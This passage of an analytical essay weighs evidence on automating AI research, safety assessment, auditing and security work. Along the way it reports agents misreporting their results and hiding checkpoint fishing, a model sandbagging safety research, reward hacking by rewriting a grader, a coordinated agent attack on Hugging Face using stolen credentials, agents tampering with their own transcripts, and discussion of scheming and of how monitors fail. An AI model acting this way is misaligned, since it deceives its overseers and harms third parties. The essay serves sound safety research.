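Agents did much worse in two studies where they had to do original AI research. Neither study was about alignment, but alignment research also needs new ideas and sound conclusions.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to invent a better way to further train a model. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human method that neither agent had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

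Both agents overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described this in its own notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned it in its write-up, and Sol left it out of its write-up. Both also presented existing ideas as new. Epoch's researchers found this out only by checking every result, so the task's score did not by itself give people reliable feedback. A lab that read only the write-ups would have believed that its agents had successfully invented new methods.

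Newer models did better, but still not as well as the human paper, which was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among the models by partly rebuilding the published method, without saying so. This suggests that thinking of the idea was not the agents' only difficulty.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on research tasks with no score to aim for. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

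The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken. They then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. As instructed, they got reviews from other AI tools, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The authors later made many of the same criticisms. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

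Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred way of answering the question. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the result was not peculiar to one model or its software. The most useful comparison is with Anthropic's August study, where Opus 4.8 also did the work and beat 28 researchers' proposals when it could track its progress on several benchmarks. For the two papers, it had to judge its own progress, and it did not produce acceptable work. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the missing score is only one possible explanation.

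### A model that chose experiments better than experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a newer study with more favorable results, measured how well models decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. The same coding agent carried out everyone's experiments, to separate these decisions from programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight AI research tasks, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

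The model's score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on average, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

This does not contradict the two earlier studies. Opus 5.5 is a newer model, so part of the difference may be progress. The tasks also came with a problem that someone had already chosen and a quick, accurate score, and they did not require inventions. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new components in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in the experts' submissions.

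On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the score from the model, telling it that a score existed but not how they calculated it. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54. The older Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion, from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts could see the score. Still, this is the most direct evidence available of how much a model's research depends on a visible score.

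When the score was hidden, both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the hidden score poorly. Jaffe and Sherburn could see this because they had the real score, but in ordinary research, people might have only the model's own test.

They also noticed that the best experts began by repeating an experiment to see how much its result varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments in this way, so it was more likely to mistake a lucky run for a discovery, which is superstitious learning on a small scale.

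### From scored to unscored work

Scored tasks are arguably a lab's best protection against superstitious learning. In simulations by Rahmandad and colleagues, every way of learning found the best strategy when results came immediately, and a benchmark gives results within hours. If an agent's method fails, the lab finds out the same day, while it is still using the same model. It can repeat the test with its next model to see whether the result changes.

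frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues on these grounds that the field should build a large benchmark of safety research tasks. It would tell researchers which tasks they can hand to which model, and free them for work that has no score, such as deciding what to measure. It might also expose a model that deliberately does safety research badly, which frmsaul reports that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing. A lab without such a benchmark might conclude from that model's poor work that AI is simply no good at safety research.

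On the other reading, good scores encourage a lab to trust its models with unscored work. Suppose Larkfield gives its assistant 80 scored tasks and 20 unscored ones. The assistant gets 76 of the scored tasks right, and the lab concludes that it is 95 percent reliable. If the assistant gets only half of the unscored tasks right, 10 of its 14 errors are in the unscored work, where nobody sees them. When the next model gets 79 of the scored tasks right, Larkfield will trust it more with everything, even if it is no better at the unscored tasks.

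Judging AI's help with alignment by scored tasks would create a selection effect. Those tasks are not a fair sample of alignment research, because they have scores only where people understand the work well enough to say what success looks like. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) makes the same point about benchmarks in general, which favor work that is easy to grade. On Epoch's everyday work, such as planning research projects, the best two models averaged 65 percent.

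Anthropic hopes to bridge the gap with weak-to-strong supervision itself. It suggests that if agents found a method that worked across many fields, it could use that method to train models to judge "fuzzier" research that has no clear measure of success. But calculating a PGR requires a student trained on correct labels, so it is possible only where somebody already has the correct answers. For fuzzier research, the lab would have to assume that the method still worked. The April experiment is a reason to be careful about that assumption. One of the two methods that Anthropic carried over from chat replies improved results on math but made them worse on code, and in both cases the researchers had correct answers to check it against.

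## What mistakes can AI-assisted safety analysis hide?

A lab needs a safety assessment before it releases a model, and a server can't score that assessment as it can a weak-to-strong experiment. Someone has to judge how safe the model is from dozens of imperfect tests. If AI agents do much of that work, they may make mistakes that nobody notices. The most detailed case for expecting this is *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

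### How the argument runs

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a lab that uses each generation of agents to study the next. The agents help to estimate the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is reassuring, the lab releases the model, which then helps to assess its own successor. To keep sabotage out of the argument, they assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either. The argument has four premises:

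1. A safety assessment depends on hard-to-check tasks.
2. On those tasks, human approval is a poor guide to whether the work is correct.
3. AI agents' errors are likely to be harder to spot than people's.
4. A lab cannot safely correct such errors by trial and error.

If all four are true, a lab could conclude in good faith that a dangerous model is safe.

One hard-to-check task is deciding what a proxy shows. Suppose Larkfield's new model tells the truth in 98 percent of simulated conversations. A researcher has to judge what this implies about how the model would behave if it ran a company's servers for a month, and there is no answer key for that. Another is combining many results that may be wrong for the same reason. Even work that looks mechanical involves judgment. For example, an agent that red-teams a model has to choose which behaviors to look for and how to interpret ambiguous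 replies.

To argue that people judge such work badly, Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium, the aether, and abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. The paper also cites errors by recent models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29 percent of samples. These figures show that models make serious errors, but not that people overlook them, because the labs caught these errors.

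Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about part of the work. He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, though other kinds may be especially hard to evaluate. But much of that record comes from scientists correcting mistakes over decades, and individual judgments along the way were often wrong. Carlsmith's optimism therefore depends partly on whether alignment researchers will get the same chance to correct their mistakes.

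They often do with today's models, because misaligned behavior is usually easy to catch and does limited damage. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* The fourth premise is mainly about stronger models, where the first overlooked error could be catastrophic. A lab might learn to trust its AI-assisted assessments while mistakes do little damage, and keep trusting them after mistakes become dangerous.

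### Are AI errors harder to spot?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for the third premise, and the evidence for them is uneven.

AI-assisted safety analysis can hide subtle errors because developers train models on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent at Larkfield, a hypothetical AI lab, makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones in a year. Reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones, so they miss 26 of the 100. Larkfield then trains the agent on the reviewers' verdicts. This removes nine tenths of the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones, which the reviewers rarely marked down. The next year the agent makes 28 errors, and reviewers miss about 19 of them.

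The training helped, but the errors that matter, those that nobody caught, fell by only about a quarter. The lab sees only that its reviewers now find 9 errors instead of 74, and it could conclude that its agent had become eight times as reliable. Undetected errors would increase only if training replaced obvious errors with subtle ones, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often it does.

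There is some evidence that training discourages candor. Greenblatt told Transformer that training "incentivizes not pointing out issues in your own work", because the model would lose reward for doing so. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model had not flagged but identified immediately when asked. Reviewers can therefore catch some of these errors by asking the model directly.

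Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could read the name and behave well. A strange mistake can also be easier to notice, and once somebody has seen this one, a simple search will find every repetition. The danger is greatest the first time, or when the clue is too faint for a person to see. Models can sometimes recognize who wrote a text from subtle features of the writing, so an agent's writing style alone could reveal a test to the model.

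A more speculative reason is that the solution to aligning a very capable model may rest on arguments that people cannot follow. Mathematics has a partial answer, which is to have a computer check the argument. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-written proof about the equations of fluid flow, with a 166-page report. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that it took 17 hours to translate the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, and run the check. People then had to confirm only that the statement in Lean matched the mathematical claim. In alignment, writing that statement is the hard part, because nobody knows how to express "this model will not deceive us" in a form a computer could check.

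The volume of research could also hide errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a research scope and access to papers and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The two researchers estimate that reviewing it all would take them months, and they found no major scientific error in what they had checked. Their experience suggests that agents can produce research faster than people can review it, but not that the unreviewed work is bad.

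A lab could leave unread studies out of its safety assessment. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the lab asks an agent to choose the most important ones to read, it has to trust the agent's judgment.

The remaining reason is that agents built from the same model, or trained on similar data, make the same mistakes. Several researchers have measured this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli took the majority answer as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

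effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4 to 6 independent votes on three such sets of questions, about twice as many as the nine models. This is the relevant comparison, but it favors people because the answer most people gave was treated as correct, so any mistake that most of them shared was not counted.

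Better models still make many of the same errors as one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with about 0.2 for a group of weaker models. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, even though three different companies built them. Some of these shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key, which would cause accurate judges to be marked wrong on the same questions. Judging replies is also much simpler than judging research. Still, this reason has the most direct evidence of the five, and it shows why a lab gains little by asking a second leading model to confirm the first one's conclusion.

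### Ten reassuring studies

Correlated errors do the most damage when a lab combines its evidence. Suppose Larkfield's agents run ten studies of whether a new model is safe, and all ten come out reassuring. A safe model would always pass such a study, and a dangerous one would pass a third of the time, so each result favors "safe" by 3 to 1. If the studies are independent, Larkfield can multiply these odds:

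3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

Now suppose that all ten studies share an assumption, such as that the model cannot tell when someone is testing it. There is a 10 percent chance that the assumption is false, and in that case every study looks reassuring whatever the truth. A safe model still passes all ten. A dangerous model passes all ten if the assumption is false (0.1), or if the assumption is true and the model gets lucky ten times (0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰, or about 0.00002). The combined evidence is therefore

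1 / (0.1 + 0.00002) ≈ 10 to 1

If Larkfield initially thought the model was equally likely to be dangerous or safe, it should now put the chance of danger at 1 in 11. Treating the studies as independent would instead give a chance of 1 in 59,050.

| Reassuring studies | Odds if independent | Odds with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
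| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

After three studies, Larkfield has most of the evidence it can get from studies that rely on this assumption. A thousand more would not raise the odds above 10 to 1, because there is a 10 percent chance that the assumption is false. It would do better to split ten studies evenly between this assumption and an unrelated one that is equally likely to be false. The odds would then be 9.6 × 9.6, or about 93 to 1. AI assistance makes extra studies easy to run, but it doesn't make new assumptions as easy to find, particularly if one model designs all the studies.

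In practice, even a safe model sometimes fails a test. If the assumption is true, and a safe model passes each study 90 percent of the time while a dangerous one passes 30 percent of the time, each pass still favors "safe" by 3 to 1. But with a 10 percent chance that the assumption is false, ten passes in a row favor "safe" by only about 4 to 1. When the assumption is true, a safe model would pass all ten only about a third of the time, so the streak is a reason to doubt the assumption. If the model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous beforehand, the streak raises the chance that the assumption is false from 10 percent to about 39 percent. Larkfield's staff would probably take a perfect record as support for the assumption.

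This can happen even if none of the ten studies contains a mistake, so a reviewer could check every line and approve them all. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which ten papers all rely on one theory of how models come to behave as they do. They warn that people will overlook many such connections, and that a change in the model can create new ones. For instance, if a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed it could not would fail at the same time.

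The weak point of the calculation is the 10 percent, which Larkfield would have to guess. At 1 percent the ten studies would be worth about 100 to 1, and at 30 percent about 3 to 1. A lab that has never listed its assumptions has no basis for choosing among these percentages.

### Would people do better?

Research done by people has the same faults, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that looked for mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, mostly from two leading conferences, and flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. People examined 316 of the flags and confirmed 263. If the same share of all the flags is correct, the average paper still contained almost four mistakes after expert reviewers had accepted it, plus any the checker missed. More than half of the flags concerned mathematics or formulas, so the count is a poor measure of how often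 researchers drew the wrong conclusion.

Human reviewers also miss many errors. In experiments at medical journals, they found only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in papers. AI reviewers seem to do better. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a trial with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them for about 30 cents per paper. The weakest of the eleven systems tested found 30, and all eleven together found 93. The comparison with humans is rough because the human figures come from different papers and errors, but the gap is large.

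Litvak's result is consistent with the studies of AI judges, even though pooling the systems helped so much, because a vote among judges needs a majority to be right, while a single reviewer is enough to find an error. Even so, the systems tended to miss the same errors. Seven errors in 100 were missed by all eleven systems, compared with the roughly one in 6,500 expected if they had missed errors independently at their individual rates.

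All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. One paper lost its statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every excluded participant, and no system flagged its absence. This is worrying for safety work, where the most serious flaw in an assessment may be a test that nobody ran. The AI reviewers also made many comments, including 512 from GPT-5.5 on the ten papers. Litvak did not check how many of the comments were right, apart from those that identified his changes. Someone sorting through 50 comments per paper might stop reading before reaching the important one.

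In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. They credited AI reviewers with some good catches, such as a physiologically impossible heart rate that resulted from researchers reporting numbers in the wrong order. Only one reviewer, an AI, asked how a device could have both no protective layer and a protective coating. A careful reader can find such contradictions in the text itself.

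AI-assisted safety analysis can hide flaws in research methods. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in the methods of AI-run studies. Auditors who saw only the finished manuscript judged 53.7 percent of cases correctly, barely better than chance. With records of the work behind the manuscript, accuracy rose to 81.5 percent. Reviewers, human or AI, who read only a lab's final report are therefore unlikely to detect such flaws reliably.

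AI help can also work on a task close to a real safety assessment. Anthropic gave a person and an automated auditing agent five models to examine, three of which behaved as saboteurs. They identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless ones. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, so luck is unlikely to explain the result, but the sabotage was overt and the sample was tiny.

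These results weaken the claim that AI errors are harder to spot, because the difficulty depends on who reviews the work. A lab with several AI reviewers and full records would probably catch more errors in an agent's study than a journal's reviewers catch in a person's. The claim is stronger for omissions and shared assumptions, and an overall safety assessment is also most vulnerable to these errors.

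### Investigators who relied on AI analysts

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test contacted one another without permission, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why, within a scope agreed with the company. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts alone to 10,000 novels.

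The three people working on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could not read all the transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behavior, picked out striking passages and wrote well over a thousand pages. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits.

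The AI agents doing the analysis made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believe that a reasonable person with enough time would not have made most of these errors. This supports the idea that agents make unfamiliar mistakes, although the investigators did catch these.

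More subtly, the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. One analyst's summary of the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too serious, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were organizing the attack.

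The investigators did not see either analyst state anything plainly false. The problem was what the first analyst left out, so checking its summary sentence by sentence would not have exposed it. The second opinion made the problem worse, as one would expect when both come from the same model.

The investigators themselves read many of the messages and parts of many transcripts. An analyst had usually chosen those parts, so this check could catch a misread passage more easily than a missed one. They also read some passages picked at random and some that OpenAI's researchers had pointed out. To test a method for reconstructing when each action took place, they compared 20 of the reconstructed times with OpenAI's records and found them accurate to within a few minutes.

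The investigators' best check tested whether they had the right data. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and had an analyst search for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. In an earlier version of this check, the investigators had learned that their first 285 or so transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack, a share OpenAI later put at roughly 30 percent. They then got a much fuller set and substantially revised their account. The check worked because it compared the transcripts with a separate record instead of asking an analyst whether anything seemed to be missing.

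Several possibilities remained that METR could not rule out:

- The analysts had probably made further errors that nobody caught.
- Their choice of anecdotes may have made the agents look better intentioned, or better coordinated, than they were.
- GPT-5.6 Sol may have lied in some of its analysis. The investigators noticed no such case but were not confident that they would have. About 5 percent of the agents under investigation had run on the same model.
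- Some agents had altered small parts of their own transcripts, and a much more skillful alteration might have left no trace.

These doubts apply more to claims about what the agents wanted, which depend on how an analyst read the messages, than to message counts, which anyone can check. One sweep found that at least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50 percent, using looser criteria that included some other kinds of tampering.

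Albergotti reports that Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, semi-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation". But METR says a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI. So AI assistance made the investigation possible, but the result was less reliable than a human investigation of a simpler incident would have been. A lab that compares AI-assisted analysis only with no analysis will find that it helps, but won't learn how often it is wrong.

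### How many alarms are real?

METR's experience prompted Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, to measure how well AI auditors find misbehavior that people had already located. They ran auditors based on five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on agents' logs that METR's human reviewers had labeled. The logs contained reward hacking and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. In one log, an OpenAI model had changed the function that graded its work so that it always passed. Every auditor recognized that as reward hacking.

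An auditor can catch more misbehavior if it also flags more innocent logs, so a catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate. When Hall and Thompson allowed auditors to flag 5 percent of the innocent logs, the strongest caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging.

How useful this is depends on how common misbehavior is. Suppose a lab audits 10,000 logs, of which 1 percent contain sandbagging:

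| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad logs | 80 | 20 |
| 9,900 good logs | 495 | 9,405 |

The auditor flags 575 logs, but only 80 of them, or about 14 percent, are bad. Catching every bad log would raise that share to just 17 percent, because most of the flagged logs are good ones, which are far more common. If 10 percent of all logs were bad, 64 percent of the same auditor's flags would be correct.

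The auditor still saves a great deal of work, since people read 575 logs instead of 10,000. But they would find nothing wrong in six out of seven, and could easily conclude that the alarms rarely matter and start to skim. Nobody reads the 20 bad logs that the auditor missed, or the 9,405 good ones that it correctly passed.

Hall and Thompson conclude that auditors like these are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. The estimate corrects the share of flagged logs for both kinds of error:

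share of bad logs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0575 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 1 percent, which is right. But a small error in the lab's assumed false-alarm rate can distort the estimate. If the rate on the lab's own logs is 6 percent instead of 5, the auditor flags 6.74 percent of the logs, and the lab, still using 5 percent in the formula, concludes that 2.3 percent are bad. If the false-alarm rate is actually 4 percent, the formula gives a negative number. Such estimates are therefore much more reliable for common misbehavior than for the rare kind that worries safety researchers most.

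The catch rates may also be higher than auditors would achieve in real use. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging logs by telling a model to sabotage a task, then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. A model that underperformed without being told to might leave fewer clues. And because people supplied the labels, the test measures how often an auditor agrees with a person, so an auditor that overlooks the same misbehavior as the person is scored as correct.

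## Does security work give clearer feedback than alignment work?

Hall and Thompson could check their AI auditors only against labels that people had supplied. In security work, a computer can often supply the answer, for example by confirming that an input crashes a program or that a proof contains no invalid step. A lab should therefore find it easier to learn whether AI assistance helps its security work than whether it helps its alignment work. This advantage is much larger for some security tasks than for others, and the table lists them starting with those that give the clearest feedback.

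| Security task | When the lab learns how it went | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that code has some property | As soon as a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof | Whether that property is the one that matters |
| Reproducing a suspected bug | As soon as the program fails as predicted | How serious the bug is, and how many others remain |
| Patching a bug | At once for the known attack, later for side effects | Whether a variant of the attack still works |
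| Reviewing code | Soon for flaws the reviewer flags, late or never for the rest | How many flaws the reviewer missed |
| Keeping intruders out | Only when somebody detects a breach | Whether an intruder got in unnoticed |

### Proofs about software

In formal verification, people write a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and prove mathematically that the program meets it for every allowed input. A proof checker such as Lean then verifies the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models well, because if a model produces nonsense, the checker will reject the proof and the model will have to try again. A polished write-up or the model's good reputation can't influence the checker, so a lab is unlikely to develop superstitions about which proofs are valid.

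Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest test of this so far, a collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company. The two companies started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to open-source libraries to see whether they crash. This method, called fuzzing, can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 fuzz tests from 123 libraries that the compiled program exits normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 MB.

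*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length of the proofs in its title. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian news site OpenNET, reports that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The checker verifies the proofs, which are too long for a person to review. Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the libexpat library, and Claude prepared fixes for them.

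The project took a few weeks, whereas experts needed years to verify seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. This comparison isn't a fair measure of the speedup, because the seL4 proof covers everything the code is supposed to do, a far stronger result than the absence of crashes. Still, the gap is so large that AI assistance almost certainly helped. When AI is said to have helped with alignment, it is rarely this clear what would have happened without it.

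### The right specification

A login function that accepted every password could pass Anthropic's test, because it would never crash. The proofs also assume that each program runs alone, in a single thread, on a simplified model of a RISC-V chip and the Linux operating system. EconoTimes notes that the proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof checker can't establish whether the formal description matches the real program or whether the specification captures what people want. Their company, Runtime Verification, works on formal verification, so it has an interest in this point, but they support it with examples. One research team asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the paper that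 introduced the method Etcd uses. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's own code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but only about 46 percent on matching the code.

The specification can go wrong just as quietly. In another of their examples, researchers gave an AI translator this false piece of reasoning:

3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51

The right answer is 3² × 5 = 45. The translator's formal version of the statement specified that x was a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable, and a lab that counted accepted proofs would have recorded it as a success.

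Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. Of these, 89.5 percent compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. About a third of the statements that passed the automatic check therefore meant something else. If the lab judged the agent by the share that compiled, it would become more confident with further practice without discovering this problem.

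Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this risk by proving things about the compiled program instead of a model's paraphrase of it, and by taking the specifications from existing tests. Andrews and Zhang (2026) dealt with the risk differently in *Formalizing CPython*. They had agents copy parts of CPython, the standard program for running Python code, into Lean. The agents tested each copied function against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then had to accept the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

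Sometimes people have already agreed on the specification. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib follows its published standard.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An exploit is an attack that uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner doesn't allow. Anyone can see whether one works, which makes AI's skill at writing exploits fairly easy to measure. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a test on 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Claude Mythos Preview had five attempts at each flaw, and 181 of the 250 attempts produced an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose.

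Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly a large improvement at exploiting flaws.

It could not reach a similar conclusion about finding flaws, because the public evidence came mostly from what companies discovered after they got access. Across 21 organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Larkfield had the same difficulty when its staff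 and computing power grew along with its use of AI.

One case seems to show a much smaller gain. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. This is a weak test, though, because even a far better model would find little in code with few flaws left. Epoch AI suspects that the practical gain is mainly fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter. A model that can write an exploit can use it to confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

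A lab could separate the effect of a newer model from the effect of more spending by giving an old and a new model the same budget and the same code to search. It would also have to check the flaws they found, which takes much longer than searching. *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects by May. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 91 percent, according to Slashdot's *Mythos Detected 23,000 Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects*. That rate may not hold for the other 21,000 if the firms started with the most convincing cases.

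A flaw's severity is also harder to confirm than its existence, since severity depends on how people use the software and what an attacker can already do. Help Net Security describes 27 findings, of which the model rated the severity of 14 incorrectly, 13 of them too high. A security team that followed the model's ranking would have spent time on the wrong flaws, even though they were real.

### Flaws that don't crash anything

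A logic bug breaks a rule that the developers intended but may never have written down. For example, Larkfield's systems might let an agent read the answers to its own safety test because someone gave it access to the wrong folder. Every program would run normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The paper describes four ways of using language models to find them, of which the simplest worked best.

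When several programs are meant to do the same thing, researchers can find bugs by comparing them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security company used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to look for differences in behavior between major cryptographic libraries and found several problems. If two libraries treat the same security certificate differently, at least one of them probably has a bug. But if both contain the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it. Larkfield can't make this kind of comparison because it has only one set of access rules, so someone has to decide what each agent should be able to read.

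### Patches and code review

A developer can quickly test a patch by repeating the attack it is supposed to stop. It takes longer to learn whether the patch breaks another feature or blocks only one version of the attack, and whether maintainers will accept it. The AI bug-finding project FuzzingBrain reported 62 new flaws, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. Judging the project by discoveries rather than fixes therefore gives a count 72 percent higher, although some fixes may simply have been slow to arrive.

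Even a count of discoveries may need correcting. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that Claude finds in open-source software, with separate totals for those it has reported and those that maintainers have acknowledged or patched. In November 2026 it lowered three of the totals after it found that many reported flaws duplicated its other findings and withdrew some others. Anthropic could make the correction because it keeps a record of each finding.

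Code review gives less complete feedback. When a reviewer flags a flaw, a developer can check it, but a flaw the reviewer misses produces no signal until something goes wrong. Anthropic partly addressed this problem with the test described earlier, where its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

A strength of the design is that each bug had caused an incident, so nobody had to guess whether it mattered. Each had also slipped past skilled engineers, which means the reviewer would have added something to the existing process. But the result doesn't count false alarms, and a reviewer that objected to every change would have scored 100 percent. The sample also includes only bugs that eventually caused a visible incident, so it might miss a hole that lets an intruder copy files without disturbing the website.

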